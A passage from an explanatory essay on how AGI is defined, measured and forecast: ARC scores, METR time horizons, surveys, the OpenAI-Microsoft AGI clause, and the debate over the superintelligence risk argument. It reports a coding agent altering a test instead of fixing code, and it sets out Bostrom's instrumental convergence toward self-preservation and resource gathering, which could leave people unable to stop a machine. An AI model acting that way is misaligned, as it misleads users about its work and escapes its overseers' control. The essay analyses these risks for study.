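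Chollet also listed ARC's weaknesses. Nobody had shown that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and some puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He expected that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and compared it to the hopes researchers had once had for chess.

### From below 20% to near saturation

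AI systems scored poorly on ARC for years. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a three-month public contest in 2020, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best early systems searched through combinations of small hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. More than 1,430 teams entered, and the best reached 55.5% with limited computing power.

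In December 2024 the competition's organisers announced that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%. Chollet called this a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks, but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, and that year's competition winner scored only 24%. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models had nearly saturated the original benchmark by September 2026.

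| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best systems | below 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24.0% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Reasoning models | near saturation |

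The human baselines are easy to misread because they describe what groups solved, not how a typical person scores. In 2019 Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2 the organisers kept puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. If ten people each had a 40% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it 95% of the time, even though each person would fail more than half of such puzzles.

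The extra computing used by o3 is also hard to interpret. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge and experience but not computing power, so the extra computing does not make o3 less intelligent by that formula. Chollet suggested that others might want to add computing, time or energy to the definition, and a company that has to pay for every answer would certainly want to.

By Chollet's definition, we can't tell how intelligent a model is from its ARC score alone, so a rise in scores isn't necessarily a rise in intelligence. The scores measure skill at new puzzles, but his formula also divides by what the system already knew and how much it had practised. A developer who trained a model on a hundred thousand imitation puzzles would raise its score by giving it more experience, which the formula should count against it. Keeping the test puzzles private rules out the simplest kind of cheating,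 so the scores are still good evidence that models can now find unfamiliar rules from a few examples. In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine-learning technique could do this.

*PotARCin* raises a different doubt, about whether a model that prints the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. A person who has worked out the rule "keep the most common shape" could also say which of two new grids follows it. If a model can't, its correct answer is weaker evidence of an ability than the same answer from a person.

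The organisers have responded to rising scores by changing the test. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a version that replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview, which had six games of eight to ten levels, each level adding something new. Systems were ranked by the levels they completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. A system could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which left room for a great deal of trial and error.

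For the full version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a planned score that would compare how many actions people and machines need. This is much closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions were. In 2019 he had proposed something similar, scoring solvers by how much feedback they need before they can reliably solve a puzzle.

The organisers want every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and say this helps to identify what AI still lacks. Low scores on a new version are therefore partly a result of how they chose the tasks. Critics can fairly complain that such a series will always seem to show AI falling short, however much it improves. Chollet answers that no fixed set of tasks can settle the matter, because developers start preparing for it once they know what it contains. Both points seem right, so the time systems take to master each new version may be more informative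 than their scores at the start.

### General and universal

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that a system that can compute anything in principle may still be hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

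Chollet had drawn the same distinction six years earlier. He used "general" for intelligence that can handle new tasks across the range of human life, and "universal" for intelligence that can handle any task that could arise in our universe. He compared general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. Our minds have similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

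The No Free Lunch theorem implies that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three digits, and after any two digits the third is 0 in one sequence and 1 in the other. Every method of prediction is therefore right for exactly half of the sequences. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by not counting all environments equally, but their measure then depends on the reference machine.

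LeCun is right that people are specialised when we compare them with every possible problem. With ten on-off switches as input, there are 2^1024 possible yes-or-no rules, or about 10^308, and almost all of them have no pattern. The only way to learn such a rule is to memorise its 1,024 cases. But we rarely need to, so this failure is weak evidence about whether a system is general in Chollet's sense. Hassabis is right about the distinction, though his appeal to unlimited time and memory doesn't help much with real systems. A person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation by hand, but would be too slow to forecast tomorrow's weather. Anyone who claims that a system is generally intelligent needs to specify the range of tasks and the resources the system may use.

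### Leaving the mind out

Legg and Hutter would call Block's lookup machine intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, regardless of how it worked. Leike and Hutter use such a table in a proof, where it can come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do over a long enough period. Legg and Hutter treat Searle's room the same way. For them, understanding is of no practical concern unless it affects performance, in which case their measure already counts it.

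Under Chollet's definition, the lookup machine is instead unintelligent, as Block concluded, though the definition doesn't mention understanding. The machine has its answers before the test begins, so the difficulty term is zero and so is its score. But an examiner has to know what the machine started with and what it learned to work this out. Block would say that this concedes his point, because identical behaviour is no longer enough to show that two machines are equally intelligent. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Treating it as one sign seems a sensible way to use Chollet's definition.

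Because both definitions leave out the mind, Legg and Hutter can compare a chess computer with a simple learning program without first settling what consciousness is, and Chollet can give the same puzzles to people and machines. Both definitions would pass McDermott's test, since anyone can check a claim such as "G0034 learns new puzzles from three examples."

Readers may still draw some of the same inferences from these definitions as they do from the word "intelligent". Legg and Hutter's definition includes breadth, so a high score would by itself establish a general ability. But real tests use only a sample of environments, and testers have to infer how a system would perform in the rest. ARC requires a larger inference, from coloured grids to the whole range of human tasks, and Chollet warned that nobody had shown it to be sound.

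A single number can also lead readers to infer a single cause. In the toy case, B's score was the sum of its rewards in two environments, and it might have earned those rewards by unrelated means. Chollet encourages this inference more strongly by writing of "the process of intelligence" that produces a system's skills. But his formula only averages over tasks, so a system could score well even if it learned each kind of task in a different way.

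Neither definition gives grounds for saying that a system understands or feels anything. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a reward is a number that the environment sends, and an agent can score well by following a fixed table of actions, though the words "goal" and "reward" can make the agent sound as if it wants to succeed. The phrase "ability to achieve goals" also appears in arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous, where it matters a great deal whether the system has its own goals or only does well by a measure someone else chose.

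## Forecasts and contracts that depend on when AI becomes generally intelligent

Researchers can study intelligence for decades without agreeing on a definition, but a forecast or contract needs an event that either has or hasn't happened by a certain date. Surveys have asked AI experts when machines will outperform people at everything, forecasting sites collect predictions of when AGI will arrive, and OpenAI and Microsoft once made much of their partnership depend on its arrival. In each case, the answer has depended heavily on the wording.

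### Two questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey included two questions about the same prospect. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The other, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for this did not reach 50% until 2116.

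The dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, reads scans, operates and talks to relatives. If machines did and coordinated all these tasks better and more cheaply, nothing in the job would require a surgeon. Anyone who gives the "every task" event a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give the "every occupation" event at least roughly the same chance by then. Laws and customs can't explain the delay, because respondents were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

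The preliminary questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured such a hard case will probably give a later date. The word "intelligence" may also have made the other date earlier, by leading respondents to imagine one general ability that would let machines do every task at about the same time, instead of a list of jobs automated one by one. The survey can't separate these explanations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers an earlier round with 352 researchers, also reported a gap, with the "every task" event about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

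Both dates also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. These forecasts are three years old and predate models that reason at length before answering. They are more useful as evidence of how experts respond to a question than as predictions of what will happen in the 2040s.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the history of their agreement, which included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to TechRadar, only OpenAI could originally trigger the clause, so it decided when to declare AGI and stood to gain from declaring it early.

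OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify whether to count that work by hours, wages or occupations. In December 2024 The Information reported a more concrete definition from documents OpenAI had given investors. Under an agreement made in 2023, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

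An accountant can check that figure, but it depends on the market as much as on what the system can do. A chatbot no better than today's might eventually earn $100 billion if enough people subscribed. A far more capable system might never earn that much if competitors quickly copied it. The phrase "ability to generate" also left room for dispute, since the two companies could have disagreed about profits not yet earned.

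In October 2025 the companies handed the decision to outsiders. By the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Much still depended on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
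- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI was reached. But the panel would still have decided when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft ended. If OpenAI had owed a tenth of $40 billion in yearly revenue, a verdict one year earlier would have saved it $4 billion. Appointing experts settles who decides, but experts who disagree about what AGI means will also disagree about whether a company has built it.

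In April 2026 the companies replaced most of this with fixed dates, despite having strong incentives to find a workable definition of AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Two months earlier, the companies had said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Willison and The Verge both took the new wording to mean that the clause is dead, which seems the natural reading.

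### How a forecasting site decides

Forecasting sites need a definition that strangers can use to check the outcome, so they can't leave it to negotiation. Metaculus, where people publish and compare predictions, has two long-running questions about AGI. Each requires a single system that can do four things.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with expert-style probing, images and audio |
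| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd-type sentences | Average 90% on exam questions across many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American admissions exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Games or handiwork | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

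Under the stricter question, a system that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis but couldn't assemble the car would not count as AGI. A forecaster who gives a late date may therefore mostly be predicting slow progress in robot dexterity.

AI can now do most of the tasks on the weaker list, but there is still no agreement that it is generally intelligent. Systems have passed 90% on Winograd-type sentences and beaten real people in a Turing test, and GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well inside the top quarter. But neither the Winograd designers nor Jones and Bergen took such results as proof of general intelligence. The exact terms are also hard to apply, because the question allows a system to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which outsiders can't check for a model trained on much of the internet. Precise criteria determine how the forecast resolves,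 but people who already thought the tasks were poor evidence of general intelligence have no reason to change their minds when a system completes them.

### Has it already happened?

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think it does, and write that "the evidence is clear". They start from Turing's 1950 paper and argue that current systems would have satisfied him. AI can do many of the clever things people do, and the best systems aren't confined to one kind of task.

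Two objections to their argument don't depend on what any model will do next. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses them of begging the question. He says we have to establish what it would be for a machine to have intelligence, and then how we could tell, before we look at evidence. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) says some of their details are wrong but objects mainly that the question treats intelligence as one thing, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the single scale. It also points out that they slip from "general intelligence" to the technical term "artificial general intelligence".

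Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mix the two kinds of disagreement. Some of their claims are factual:

- In a study of how people and models rate news sources, the verdicts often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment and models tended to answer confidently.
- Medical models sometimes stayed accurate when researchers removed key information, which suggests that they had been relying on something else, and became unstable when the questions changed slightly.
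- Models struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set their problems and correct their work.
- The proofs that models found for some of Erdős's problems mostly recombined known techniques, and some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

Researchers can repeat the news and medical studies on each new model, and the results would matter to a hospital whatever anyone calls the system. The claim about proofs has held up least well. The Riemann hypothesis didn't stay open because it was obscure, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, although their proof did combine existing ideas. The critics also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That forecast depends on how fast firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

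Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that Chen and colleagues have changed the meaning of AGI. They take the original meaning from Legg and Hutter's definition, then criticise definitions based on behaviour, citing pigeons that learned to pick out photographs of people without, in their view, grasping any abstraction. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because Legg and Hutter's definition is itself entirely about behaviour. They would do better to rely on that definition's requirement of breadth.

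A rival definition shows how much of the dispute is about the word. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, weights each at 10%, and requires a score of 100% for AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory an especially serious weakness. Chen and colleagues could accept all these results and still call GPT-5 generally intelligent, as we would a person with amnesia.

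The two sides could find out what they disagree about by betting on what a given model will do. Each would write down how likely the model is to diagnose a set of unusual patients correctly, or to run a small shop for a month without help. Where their numbers differ, they disagree about the model. If all their numbers match but only one side calls the model AGI, nothing the model does will settle the argument.

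### Forecasting a measured quantity

Forecasters can also leave out the word "intelligent." METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent on every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

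The curve is a logistic one, which we can write in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^b,

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 4 hours and b is 1. The odds on a one-hour task are then 4 to 1, or 80%, and on a 16-hour task they are 1 to 4, or 20%. The same agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If b were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes.

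A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task can be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

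Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an updated version with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling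 roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the edge of what Cotra thought likely. She could check her forecast within a year, which nobody who predicted "AGI by 2030" in 2025 has been able to do.

The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that were eight hours or longer, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. In March METR (2026) estimated that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

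Errors of this size change forecast dates only modestly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent pace. A more serious problem with extending the trend is that equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

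The time horizon also leaves out most kinds of work. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR uses times from people who are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

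The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None of the models met its standard for employees.

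*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the internal horizons are growing more slowly, which would lengthen the delay, and that their growth rate matters more to a forecast than the current gap.

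### What a vague target says about dates

Even if nobody can define AGI, it doesn't follow that AGI is a long way off, though critics of the concept sometimes draw that conclusion. Nobody can say exactly when a growing village becomes a town, but that doesn't slow its growth or stop a planner from forecasting when it will have 10,000 residents. Likewise, the difficulty of defining AGI doesn't help us predict when a machine will do a surgeon's work or a month of programming. Larson's argument that AI was not on a path to general intelligence needed separate premises about what machines could do, and later models tested those premises.

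Some capabilities have arrived earlier than expected, while the definition of AGI has stayed unclear. The researchers surveyed for the 2017 paper expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. The vagueness does not help enthusiasts either, because both sides can choose a standard that supports them. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2028" can claim success by adopting Chen and colleagues' standard, under which AGI had arrived by February 2026, and someone who says it is nowhere near can point to the forecast of full automation in 2116.

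A sceptic can reasonably ignore any date that comes without a criterion for general intelligence, and refuse to average dates that rest on different criteria. They can also doubt that progress on automatically scored tasks will carry over to work that needs judgment, which may improve more slowly because it has no automatic checker. But one round of poor results shows only how well models perform now. METR can repeat its request for new tests with each generation of models. If its staff still find none of the tests useful after horizons on programming tasks have doubled several more times, the sceptic will have evidence for a late date.

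## The argument that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous

Forecasts of general AI attract attention partly because some researchers think a machine that outdid people at everything could take control from them or kill them. The statistician I. J. Good made the first half of the argument in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the second half in 2012. Critics say the meaning of "intelligence" changes during the argument.

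### Good's machine and Bostrom's two theses

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

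Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave reasons to doubt that a superintelligent machine would be docile. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). A highly intelligent machine might do nothing but count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or calculate the digits of pi forever. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to want the same means. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its final goal if it keeps running, keeps its present goals, improves its reasoning and technology, and acquires more resources.

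Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it scores 1 if there really are 32 and 0 otherwise, and that one more check of its work would cut the chance of an error from 0.1% to 0.01%. The check raises its expected score by 0.0009, so if nothing about checking lowers its score, the machine will check again and again, using whatever resources it can get. A penalty of 0.001 per check would outweigh that gain and stop the checking. The machine's behaviour therefore depends heavily on which penalties its designers include.

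Put together, the argument has five steps, and "intelligence" has a different job in most of them.

| Step | What the word has to mean |
|---|---|
| Machines could far surpass people | Ability at nearly every intellectual task |
| Such machines could design better machines, over and over | Skill at AI research |
| A machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals | Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end |
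| Almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources | The same skill, applied to the world at large instead of one task |
| People couldn't stop a machine whose goals conflicted with theirs | Power over people |

The orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates slide from this claim to a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, since showing that a machine could have a certain goal doesn't show that it is likely to. Bostrom does offer one reason to expect strange goals, which is that a machine built to calculate pi would probably be easier to make than one with human values. This reason looks weaker now that developers start by training their systems on human writing, though a system that writes well about kindness may still not act kindly.

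### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that such AI poses an existential risk, here a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first needs general intelligence, which is the human kind to a greater degree. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals that are already fixed. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, they don't establish the conclusion.

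They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could decide on reflection that other things matter more, and a machine that thinks much better than we do should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, is no threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who decides what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view like the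 general would not also consider whether winning at Go matters. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual story, a vastly improved AlphaGo can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but not that some things are more important than winning.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that skill at reaching goals is enough for every step of the argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge any other goal by its present one. A paperclip machine considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would nearly always keep its present goal. He allows for exceptions. If a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine switched goals,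 and offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did, it would switch because that would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also separates being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A more intelligent machine can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. Similarly, a Go machine could understand that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still do it, because its goal doesn't include obeying them.

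He sees one promising way out for Müller and Cannon. It works only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. All three are contested philosophical claims, and he is sceptical that they all hold but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the risk would otherwise be 10%, and there is a 40% chance that all three claims are true. If a perfectly moral machine would be sure to spare us, the risk falls to 6%. But such a machine might not spare us. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality would favour converting our brains into something that feels more pleasure.

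Häggström's argument is stronger on the logic. People who revise a goal usually judge it by their other goals, whereas a machine with a single fixed goal would have nothing to judge it by. But he concedes that he assumes machines can have stable final goals of this kind, and it is far from obvious that a system trained on human text and then on thousands of different tasks will have just one.

Current agents also make the line look less arbitrary. When a coding agent alters a test instead of fixing the faulty code, it has stepped outside the task its user had in mind, much as the general steps back from the battle. It can do that without considering whether passing the test is worthwhile. The same model can usually explain why altering the test is cheating when asked about it in conversation. Being able to give a moral reason is therefore separate from being disposed to act on it, and developers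 have to test for both.

### The argument without the word

McDermott's test offers another way to see whether the argument depends on an ambiguity. If we call the machine G0034 and drop "intelligence" altogether, the argument becomes:

1. Developers could build a G0034 that does research, planning, programming and persuasion much better than people do.
2. Research on AI is included, so G0034 could help to build more capable successors.
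3. How well it does these things doesn't settle what results its actions will tend to produce.
4. Most results are easier to bring about for a system that keeps running and controls more resources.
5. If its actions tend towards a result that is disastrous for us, we may be unable to stop it.

This version of the argument doesn't equivocate, and it is still worrying. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) uses similar wording. It introduces the danger on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The paper describes capabilities that don't stop at the human level and "goal-oriented behavior". It still uses "superintelligence" for AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities.

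The argument does lose some support without the word "superintelligence", which suggests that a single quantity raises every ability. Its proponents then have to show that a system that excels at mathematics will also excel at strategy and persuasion. Language models' benchmark scores tend to rise together, but few benchmarks test anything like running a political campaign. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on ranking all minds on a single scale.

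Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) answers that such predictions only need intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. That is reasonable for the claim about self-improvement, just as we can say that an economy is growing even if some of its industries are not. Fuzziness matters more in the argument's last step, because whether people could stop a machine depends on its particular skills, such as breaking into computers or winning people's trust.

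### Whether intelligence can explode

In 2017 François Chollet, who later defined intelligence as efficient learning, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued mainly that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain is specialised for human life, and would probably cope badly in the body of an octopus. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. If a better brain were enough to transform the world, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be doing so. He argued that improving only the brain would achieve no more than speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

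He also cited the No Free Lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every possible world equally, while ours is orderly. His example is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 151/227 chance of heads on the next flip, or about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, so it is more general than a program that always gives 73%. But after a long run of alternating heads and tails, the rule still gives 50%, while a person sees the pattern. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule in our world, and something else could be more general than a person.

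Yudkowsky replied to the point about high IQs that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them are little guide to what a very different system could do. No person could have worked out Go alone and then beaten the masters, but AlphaGo Zero did it in three days of playing against itself. He also asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who live in situations too. As for octopuses, he pointed out that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. He thought a similar gap in capability between people and a misaligned AI would be a legitimate concern, whether or not anyone called it a gap in intelligence.

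These replies defeat the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but Chollet's remaining argument is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that science already improves itself, since better tools help to make better tools, yet progress has been roughly steady because other parts of the process become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky largely agreed about recent science but blamed human institutions. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

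An AI system's self-improvement could speed up or slow down, depending on whether each gain in research speed outweighs the extra work needed for the next gain. Suppose the first doubling of the system's research ability takes 12 months. If each doubling makes research twice as fast, but the next takes 1.5 times as much work because the easy ideas have gone, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on. Even an endless series of them would fit into 48 months, although physical limits would intervene. If each doubling instead makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next takes twice as much work, they take 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows down. Both cases involve self-improvement, and we can't tell from the definition of intelligence which is closer to the truth.

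### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A lab can automate most of its coding and still gain little speed overall. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the project goes 1.25 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise the speedup only to 1.43, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. Yudkowsky similarly guessed in 2017 that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up AI research by a factor of five at most.

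Anthropic has let outside evaluators examine how far AI is speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It also thought these models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the previous edition of February 2026, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

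Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, had leading AI agents do open-ended research on AI and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the results. They see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the models' poor performance when METR asked them to design new tests. AI research involves plenty of both kinds of task. Models can already tune a program whose speed can be measured, but a lab also has to decide which problem to work on next, and a feedback loop that needs people to make that decision can go only as fast as they do.

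### Power instead of intelligence

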